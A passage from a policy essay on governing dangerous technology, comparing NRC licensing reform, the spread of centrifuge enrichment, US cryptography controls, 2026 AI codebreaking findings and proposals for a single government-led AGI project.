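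New rules have followed quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October the agency shortened contested licensing hearings to about a year in most cases and six months in the simplest, according to Newsroom America.

Another October rule comes closest to the old arrangement. It lets companies support an application with test results and analyses from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War authorised, and both departments want more reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the demonstration. The president's order had asked for less scrutiny, with the NRC reviewing only new risks, not those the departments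 had already considered.

There is a reasonable case for faster licensing. Trump's order points out that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. When a country does without nuclear power, it often burns more coal or gas, which also harms people. But licensing was not the only obstacle, since utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more nuclear power, favour several of the current reforms but warn that sweeping change could damage public confidence in the NRC's independence, and with it the industry.

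The NRC has moved partway back to the 1954 arrangement, in which one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The president now expects it to help the industry grow and can dismiss commissioners who disagree, so promotion has more weight and oversight is less independent. But the NRC still does not develop reactors or pay companies to build them, and applicants still have to show that their designs are safe. The effect on safety will be hard to measure for years, because few of the new reactors are running and serious accidents are rare.

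In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected to the Detroit reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says the panel will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar. The panel would presumably still review a design as unusual as the Detroit breeder, but it might pay less attention to a conventional reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, which had a faulty valve.

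## The gas centrifuge: whether secrecy, companies or governments spread enrichment

For years after the war, a government that wanted enriched uranium needed something like the plants at Oak Ridge, which were too expensive for most countries and too big to hide. The gas centrifuge removed both obstacles. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department. The wartime diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

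A small plant is also hard to find. Plutonium production releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that other countries can detect in the air, but enrichment leaves no comparable trace. A diffusion plant at least uses a conspicuous amount of power. *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the CIA found one in the Soviet Union after spending months using a magazine photograph of a power station to work out where the electricity went. In 1961 a chemist at Oak Ridge judged the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant "very poor".

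Over the next few decades the Soviet state, American and German companies, a European consortium and a Pakistani weapons laboratory all held centrifuge technology. Its history therefore allows a rough comparison of how well different owners kept the same secret.

### From Virginia to the Black Sea and back

The American bomb programme initially favoured the centrifuge, which in 1941 received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. But all the work went to one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, whose machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. The improvements that later made centrifuges practical relied on engineering that predated the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks the wartime teams committed themselves too quickly to a basic design and then only adjusted it. A second laboratory might have tried a different one. After the war, the government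 had a state monopoly and a working diffusion process, so nobody in the country had much reason to reconsider the centrifuge.

Captured scientists in the Soviet Union did so instead. A group led by the German physicist Max Steenbeck, with the Austrian Gernot Zippe in charge of experiments, solved most of the mechanical problems by the early 1950s. The Soviet authorities kept Zippe away from the project for about two years, perhaps hoping that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him leave in 1956. In April 1957 he travelled by motorcycle from Vienna to a symposium in Amsterdam, although the organisers had turned him down, and found that he was still far ahead of everyone there. He spent two hours explaining what he knew to Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, and within days the Dutch had changed their approach.

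By that summer Zippe had an agreement with the German company Degussa and could no longer talk freely to Kistemaker. He then spent part of 1958 and 1959 at Beams's university, where he reproduced the Soviet advances in an unclassified project that issued detailed progress reports.

State secrecy failed twice. The Soviet government released Zippe, who knew how the centrifuge worked, and the American government let him write down what he knew because it had not yet recognised its importance. Degussa had a commercial reason to keep Zippe quiet and did so for a while, but only towards a competitor, and a company that guards its methods from rivals may still be glad to sell the machines.

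### An agreement to keep quiet

Washington had already tried to stop one such sale. In 1954 Brazil wanted to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015). The machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but the Allied authorities supervising West Germany refused permission. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation had ended. The export ban worked as long as the United States and its allies had legal power over the seller.

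Zippe's work made the problem more urgent. In February 1960, Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long different countries would need to develop centrifuges and make material for weapons.

| Type of country | Union Carbide's examples | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | About 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 years |
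| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years, with help from a highly industrial country |

These were guesses about a technology that did not yet exist on a useful scale. A plant needs many centrifuges working together, and Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two. Still, the Commission's research director thought that about twenty countries could build a plant large enough for roughly ten weapons a year. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, joked at a closed congressional hearing that the technology might come within the reach of "a group of Chicago gangsters".

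McCone and the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, wanted the allies to classify their research. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, objected that secret nuclear work in West Germany would look like a weapons programme, which the country had promised not to have. He added that German companies might suspect the Americans of protecting their own near-monopoly of reactor fuel, and ignore both governments. Hartman suggested an internationally controlled plant instead, a modest version of what Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed in 1946. His superiors preferred secrecy, though McCone said only that it was "worth trying" and admitted that it might prove almost impossible.

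The allies were more willing to restrict centrifuge research than Washington expected. American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960, and by early 1961 all four governments had put new centrifuge research under secrecy rules. Each depended on the others, since German law did not allow Bonn to classify work that the British or Dutch left open. The British warned that a country could probably build an inefficient plant from published information. Kistemaker thought that unpublished practical know-how was the part still worth protecting.

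The negotiations soon leaked to a trade journal, *Nucleonics Week*. A furious German diplomat said that if this was American classification, his government might be better off without it. In October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories with headlines about a cheaper route to the bomb, so the attempt to hide the centrifuge ended up publicizing it to governments that might never have read a physics journal.

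It also came too late to keep the technology from the communist powers. Senator Clinton Anderson asked at the hearing how secret the centrifuge was if the Russians knew how to do it. Several people in the room were most worried about China getting it, not knowing that Moscow had already given it to Beijing. The Soviet government had full control of the technology and chose to share it, with no theft, leak or company involved.

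### Closing down private research in America

General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges without secrecy. McCone told Herter that industry disliked the "dead hand of bureaucracy". The Commission could not easily dismiss the companies, because European firms were also developing centrifuges and the government wanted America to lead the world market in nuclear technology.

In April 1961 the Commission settled on a permit system. Companies that wanted access to classified centrifuge information had to follow the Commission's security rules, give it their technical data and license their inventions to it. This applied even to companies that did not want to use the government's own restricted data. Until then, nearly all restricted data had come from the Commission's contractors, who had accepted secrecy as part of the job. Now the government was claiming control over ideas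 a company might develop on its own premises and at its own expense.

The Commission's lawyers spent most of the decade trying to strengthen the legal basis for that claim. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told them he was not convinced that Congress had given the Commission power over privately produced secrets. The Commission drafted and redrafted a general rule but never issued it. It did largely shut down private centrifuge research, partly because its own contractors were so far ahead that it saw letting companies see their work as an unnecessary risk. In 1968 an industry representative complained to Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor, that this "suppression" was contrary to the American way of doing business. In the early 1970s, when the government wanted private firms to enter the enrichment business, it began giving companies access to classified information again.

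This is the closest precedent for Mark and Scher's proposal to classify dangerous AI research, including work done outside government. Besides raising a constitutional problem, such a rule would bind only Americans. Wellerstein argues that the 1960 policy left European scientists freer than their American colleagues. He somewhat understates the restrictions the Europeans accepted, since they classified their work too. But Dutch and German researchers could continue in secret, while American companies had to stop.

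The policy did keep the number of people with access small. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had ever held clearances for centrifuge technology, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons information. The most damaging theft took place in Europe, perhaps because American secrecy worked or because a spy had less to gain from an American programme that was not yet building commercial plants.

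In a 1964 memo reproduced in *The Centrifuge Conundrum (1964/1968)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wrote that controls "can only retard, not prevent" the spread of technology, but that delay was worth having. He wanted to combine secrecy with guaranteed supplies of American reactor fuel, so that other countries would have less reason to enrich their own. In November 1968 an Austrian official told Seaborg that American briefings on fuel supply might have persuaded many Europeans not to build an enrichment plant soon. Three years later Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco to build such plants. Wellerstein sees a dilemma, since tight controls slow the technology down but also encourage other countries to develop it independently.

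### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Urenco was a company created under a treaty between three governments. State bodies held the British share and much of the Dutch one, while private companies held the German share. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked from 1972 for one of Urenco's contractors, an engineering firm in Amsterdam.

Khan's work gave him access to centrifuge documents, and his employers had him translate some of them from German. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's government, and at the end of 1975 he went home with stolen designs and the names of suppliers.

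The contractor failed first by letting Khan see much more than his job required. But the Dutch government was responsible for vetting him and had some warning. When suspicions arose in 1975, his employer moved him to other work, and nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If so, the theft was partly an intelligence failure, and tighter company security would have fixed only part of the problem. Urenco had government backing, but like other commercial projects it was vulnerable because it had to show its designs to many people to get anything built. Los Alamos had fewer commercial pressures, yet Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

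Making enriched uranium required more than stolen designs. Burr describes how Khan and his associates used secret purchasing networks to acquire equipment and materials, many of them dual-use (suited to both nuclear and ordinary industrial purposes). Private companies in several Western European countries sold to them.

The profit motive helped centrifuge technology spread. A company that turned down an order could expect a competitor to take it, and its managers did not have to ask what a vacuum pump was for, though some surely guessed. Many of the sales were legal because export lists covered complete enrichment equipment but left out many of the parts. Only governments could change the lists, and they were slow. The main group of nuclear supplier countries did not agree on common controls for dual-use goods until 1992, after inspectors had found out how much Iraq had bought.

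Khan's organisation then became a supplier itself, providing Iran with designs and equipment in the 1980s and 1990s and also dealing with North Korea and Libya. Khan ran a government laboratory, and how much Pakistan's leaders knew about his sales is still disputed. If they approved, this was another case of a state passing on a technology it controlled; if they did not, officials had failed to notice that the most famous employee of the state's weapons programme was selling the technology abroad.

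### Could countries have built centrifuges anyway?

Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. On this account, supply controls such as better security in Amsterdam and stricter customs checks would have done less to contain the centrifuge than the Khan story suggests. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary manufacturing improved while the machine stayed much the same. Fourteen countries had succeeded with only minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

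Kemp even doubts that A. Q. Khan helped Iran much. The Pakistani scholar Feroz Khan writes that the network gave Iran a head start, but Kemp thinks Iran could have done better with a simpler centrifuge than the one it received.

Kemp's argument is easier to assess if the problem is divided in two:

new nuclear states = states able to build a bomb × share of them that choose to

Secrecy and export controls can reduce only the number of states able to build a bomb, not the number that want one. Kemp believes that the number of able states has grown too large to control, and that governments should reduce the threats that make states want a bomb and the prestige that comes with having one.

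The record supports Kemp's view that choice is important. Of the countries with nuclear weapons, only Pakistan relied on centrifuges for its first bombs. Several of the 21 centrifuge programmes belonged to states that already had nuclear weapons, so they aren't evidence for or against restraint. But other countries, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges and never built a weapon. Kemp thinks most such countries were content to know that they could build one, and valued their trade and alliances more than an arsenal.

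His claim that centrifuges are easy to build is less secure. If almost any state could build them alone, it is odd that Iran and Libya paid Khan for help. They may have wanted to save time, but even then the help was worth something. Libya is mixed evidence. It bought a great deal and still could not get a programme working, which Kemp attributes to weak institutions rather than technology. But he accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse. Having to make every part at home could stop a badly organised government's programme altogether, not just slow it.

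McNamara's case for delay also holds up against much of Kemp's criticism, though nobody can measure the delay precisely. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan came home. Union Carbide had predicted in 1960 that a country with little industry and some outside help would need eight years. The difference could mean that export controls slowed Pakistan down, that stolen designs helped less than people assume, or that the prediction was too optimistic. But the four-country secrecy agreement covered most of the 1960s, before there was any general treaty against acquiring the bomb, and a few years' delay matters more when diplomats are using the time to negotiate.

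Controls can also expose a programme that they fail to stop, because a buyer who has to use middlemen may be dealing with an informer. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a response to Kemp on LobeLog, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins writes that American nuclear experts have disagreed over supply and motives since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to settle the dispute. He presents Kemp's proposal as a rebalancing of policy, which is easier to defend than giving up controls altogether.

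The alternative, political restraint, rests largely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Most have kept the promise, but countries that did not want a bomb were the most likely to sign, so the treaty does not account for all of this compliance. Pakistan, India and Israel never joined. The treaty probably had the most effect on undecided governments, by reassuring them that their neighbours were under inspection too.

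The centrifuge weakens that reassurance, because inspectors are much better at checking plants they know about than at finding hidden ones. Iran was a party to the treaty while it secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, and an exiled opposition group revealed the site to the public in 2002.

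## Cryptography: government control of knowledge and software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It needs only a mathematical method and a computer, whereas even a hidden centrifuge plant needs a building, motors and a lot of precisely machined metal. From the 1970s to 2000, the American government tried to control both the methods and the programs that used them. This is the historical case closest to AI in form, because officials were trying to control ideas and code.

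### How governments lost their near-monopoly

Until the 1970s nearly everyone who could design or break a strong cipher worked for a government. The American specialists were at the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Those two jobs conflicted when IBM designed a cipher for civilian use, which the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA persuaded IBM to accept a key of only 56 bits, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Critics warned at once that a rich attacker could build a machine to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. But IBM had also strengthened the cipher against a mathematical attack that academics did not discover until about 1990, and had kept the attack secret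 at the NSA's request. For years outsiders could not tell whether the agency had made the standard better or worse, and in fact it had done some of each.

Academics ended the near-monopoly by finding a new way to share keys. Governments had sent theirs by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method by which two strangers could agree on a key over an open line. Both know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks *b* and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number received to their own secret power, and both arrive at the same key:

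(g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and the key is 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work backwards to 6 or 15, which is easy here but seemed hopeless with numbers hundreds of digits long. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given large number. Public-key methods like these protect most web traffic, but they rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, as Pimpale (2026) stresses in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

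Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, had already found both methods between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept them secret until 1997, and nobody leaked them. Its lead still lasted only a few years, because the Americans had the same ideas independently.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms export law. Hellman still took part in a conference that October, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyer he presented two students' papers in their place. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to restrict academic publication would be unconstitutional.

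A 1951 law also let the government forbid inventors to discuss their patent applications. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and on a group in Seattle that had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and officials withdrew the orders within months. The law was poorly suited to controlling cryptography because it applied only to people who sought patents.

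Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. From 1981 cryptographers could send the agency their papers before publication, and it could ask for changes. Many cooperated, but one unwilling person could defeat the scheme, which was also the weakness of Szilard's voluntary secrecy about fission. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers, and Xerox agreed. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

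### Encryption as a weapon

Export limits lasted longer because they applied to companies with products to sell. The government put encryption on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and in the 1990s it generally limited keys in exported mass-market software to 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. The stronger version had about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computers.

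The limits worked badly against people who gave software away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that put strong encryption on ordinary computers, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, the State Department ruled that an American could export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. MIT Press then published PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a book.

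In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would give telephones strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call began with a block of data that let the government recover the key for that call, and the receiving chip checked the block before decrypting the call.

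The check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 2^16, or 65,536, attempts on average. On the hardware Blaze tested, this took less than an hour and left the user with strong encryption that the government could not read. Engineers could have fixed this flaw with a longer check, but that would not have attracted customers. Few foreigners wanted a telephone that the U.S. government could tap, and criminals could buy something else.

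### The courts and the retreat of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued and, as Mark and Scher recount, complained that he was not free to teach the method, discuss it at conferences or post it online. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that software was a form of speech and that the licensing rule was therefore a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Three years later an appeals panel upheld the decision for source code, but the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

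Mark and Scher therefore warn against reading too much into the case, which binds no later court and concerned code that an academic used to communicate with other people. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind an AI model but probably not its weights, which no human can read as an argument or an explanation.

Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to end the controls. A judge in Washington had ruled for the government in a similar case, so officials might eventually have won. But by 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales to foreign firms that offered stronger protection, and online shopping needed strong encryption. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption of any strength after a one-time review,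 and lifted most restrictions on publicly available source code.

### What the weak ciphers cost

The export ciphers stayed in use long after the law changed, because programmers had built them into web software and removing old options can break old machines. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK, which let an attacker between a browser and a website alter the browser's opening message to request export-strength RSA. The website then replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had requested something stronger. The attacker could then factor the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and read the traffic. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website, still supplied such keys.

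Two months later another team described Logjam, which attacked Diffie and Hellman's exchange in a similar way. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and 82% of those shared a single 512-bit prime. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends only on the prime *p*, so after a week of computing on the shared prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

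Nobody has shown that criminals stole much with either flaw, so the known harm is that people were exposed and the software had to be repaired in a hurry. Those people were mostly ordinary users, many of them American, and they were still exposed fifteen years after the policy ended. In the 1990s, the officials who set the limits were thinking about foreign governments and criminals. They had no way to recall the software once it was in general use.

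### What investigators lost

The government had a serious case, because encryption can make a court-authorised wiretap useless. Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI for most of the 1990s, argued that terrorists and child abusers would take advantage of this. In 1997 Dorothy Denning and William Baugh, who studied crime and encryption, estimated that encryption had come up in at least 500 criminal cases worldwide and that the number was growing by at least half each year.

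The feared collapse of wiretapping came slowly, if at all. American courts began publishing figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, but the figures showed no cases in which encryption kept investigators from the content until 2012, when there were four. These figures understate the loss, because investigators rarely ask for a wiretap they expect to be useless. The problem grew once phones encrypted their contents by default. In the year to October 2015, Manhattan's district attorney could not carry out about 111 search warrants for smartphones. The FBI said there were nearly 7,800 phones it could not unlock in 2017, then admitted that it had miscounted and that the true figure was far lower.

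The largest loss may be the foreign intelligence the NSA could no longer gather, but its extent is secret. This secrecy made the public debate lopsided, because companies could count their lost sales but the agency could not describe the messages it could no longer read.

Giving investigators access to communications creates its own risks. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information related to court-ordered surveillance. The government's experts then advised people in sensitive positions to use encrypted messaging.

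### The findings of 2026

The government, which in the 1990s wanted to limit who could have strong encryption, became worried in 2026 about who could break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

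On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA's notice called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat.

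Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and the federal post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* has since identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. This family of methods includes a version of Diffie and Hellman's exchange that uses points on a curve in place of ordinary numbers.

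The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Google also paused its work, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report relies on two anonymous sources, who also said stricter rules were under discussion.

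| Measure | Nearest earlier attempt | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in codebreaking research at AI companies | Szilard's voluntary silence | Reportedly in force at three companies |
| Security clearances for sensitive work | Restricted data | Under consideration |
| First look for the NSA at significant findings | Voluntary review of papers | Under consideration |
| Limits on what customers can do with models | Export limits on software | Anthropic has introduced its own |

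On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Grubbs reports that the agency said it works with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. The NSA could be doing that and still have asked for a pause, since officials reportedly feared that China would steal the results.

### The argument over slowing research

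Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for laying theoretical foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the government's position. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully, to give defenders time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have held this view for decades.

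The discoveries support her. Two companies found weaknesses separately, much as GCHQ and the American academics had both found public-key methods. A third laboratory with a similar model could presumably do the same. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restricting researchers could leave American businesses and the government more exposed.

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to locate the disagreement. An organisation is in trouble if

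years its data must stay secret + years it needs to switch > years until someone can break its encryption

The first term matters because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. A hospital that must keep records secret for ten years and needs three years to switch to new encryption is already too late if its current encryption is broken within twelve years.

A pause helps if it delays the break, which it would do if attackers are most likely to learn the method by stealing it from an American company. It does little if they will find the method on their own. It also does harm if it slows the switch to new systems, and Grubbs thinks it will, because engineers need the same models to work out which systems are vulnerable and to design replacements. Theft is a reasonable fear, given how much Soviet spies took from Los Alamos. But a pause in new work doesn't protect the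 results already on the companies' computers. Better security would, and it would hinder defenders much less.

### What three companies can switch off

To control cryptography in the 1990s, the American government would have had to police thousands of programmers, each with a computer powerful enough for the work. If the best codebreaking now depends on a few frontier models, the government has to persuade only a few companies. On 8 December Anthropic barred customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but few people are cryptographers, and Anthropic concedes that it may block legitimate work in number theory and cipher design. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that the NSA could win the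 next fight over encryption "without firing a shot".

The change also makes it harder to object. Bernstein could sue because there was a published rule, a government licence and a refusal. The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, so a researcher whose AI model declines to help would have to prove that officials had coerced the company. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that such coercion can be unconstitutional, but a private request that a company willingly accepts would be very hard to challenge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that in this field the government was right to decide "who sees what when". If companies cooperate, the NSA may not need legal authority to restrict research. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) notes that the agency's authority to do so is unclear.

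VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and thinks it looks like smart, proactive governance. He may be right, but outsiders can't check, just as they couldn't check the Atomic Energy Commission's inspections of its own plants.

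This power does not extend abroad. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do what Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Concentration lets the American government quickly stop most of its own researchers, which it could not do in the 1990s, but stopping them may delay the technology by only months if a foreign rival continues.

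Months could still be useful if defenders spend them replacing vulnerable systems, which depends partly on what the NSA does when it learns of a weakness early. It can use that knowledge to warn the people it protects or to spy on others. With IBM's cipher, the agency served both purposes at once, and the public took years to find out. A fixed deadline for telling the operators of affected systems would limit how long the agency could keep a weakness secret for its own use.

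## Proposals for a single government-led AI project

The NSA can influence AI codebreaking research because only a few companies do it. Some people want the government to go much further and bring all of the country's most advanced AI work into one organisation, as it did with the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build AGI and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans.

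Aschenbrenner presented a government-led project mainly as a forecast. He expected officials to react as they had to Covid in early 2020, with weeks of denial followed by sudden, enormous measures. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, whose relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products privately, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. As of December 2026, the companies are still separate rivals.

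In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* gave the idea official backing by recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* quotes two of the proposed steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest procurement priority. General Groves obtained much the same priority for the bomb in September 1942. But neither step would merge any companies or forbid private development, so a government could take both and still have several rivals racing each other with more money.

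President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which put the Energy Department in charge of a national effort to use AI for science. The order centralises much less than the Manhattan Project did. The department has to bring its supercomputers, scientific datasets and specialised AI models onto one secure platform. It had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade. AI companies can join as partners, but the order does not take over any company, stop it from training models or move frontier development into a government laboratory.

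| Proposal | What one organisation would control | What would happen to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Frontier development in the United States, with allies | They would merge and work under contract |
| The commission's programme | Unclear | They would get long contracts and priority for supplies |
| The Genesis Mission | The Energy Department's computers, data and scientific models | They may join as partners |

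A president might be able to create a truly centralised AI project without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce supplies and require firms to accept defence contracts. If the government claimed most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

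### The case for one project

Security is the strongest argument for a single government-led project. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not stop China from stealing a model's weights if Chinese intelligence made that its top priority. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which similarly found that keeping out a determined state may be impossible without government help. Proper protection would mean vetting and monitoring researchers, making them work in sealed rooms and guarding the data centres. Theft also matters more than it did for the bomb, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while one who stole a bomb design still had to build the factories to make it. The original developer's safety precautions do not protect anyone from the stolen copy.

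Aschenbrenner's second reason is the chain of command. He argues that if superintelligence is a military power, an elected government should control it, constrained by courts, a legislature and officers who can refuse illegal orders. Otherwise, he says, a chief executive would have something like a private nuclear arsenal. He adds that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

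A single project could also slow down more easily than competing companies could. A company that pauses on its own may lose to a less careful one, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in that situation. A merged project could set one set of limits for everyone. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, oppose a national project but concede that stopping one American developer would be easier than stopping several.

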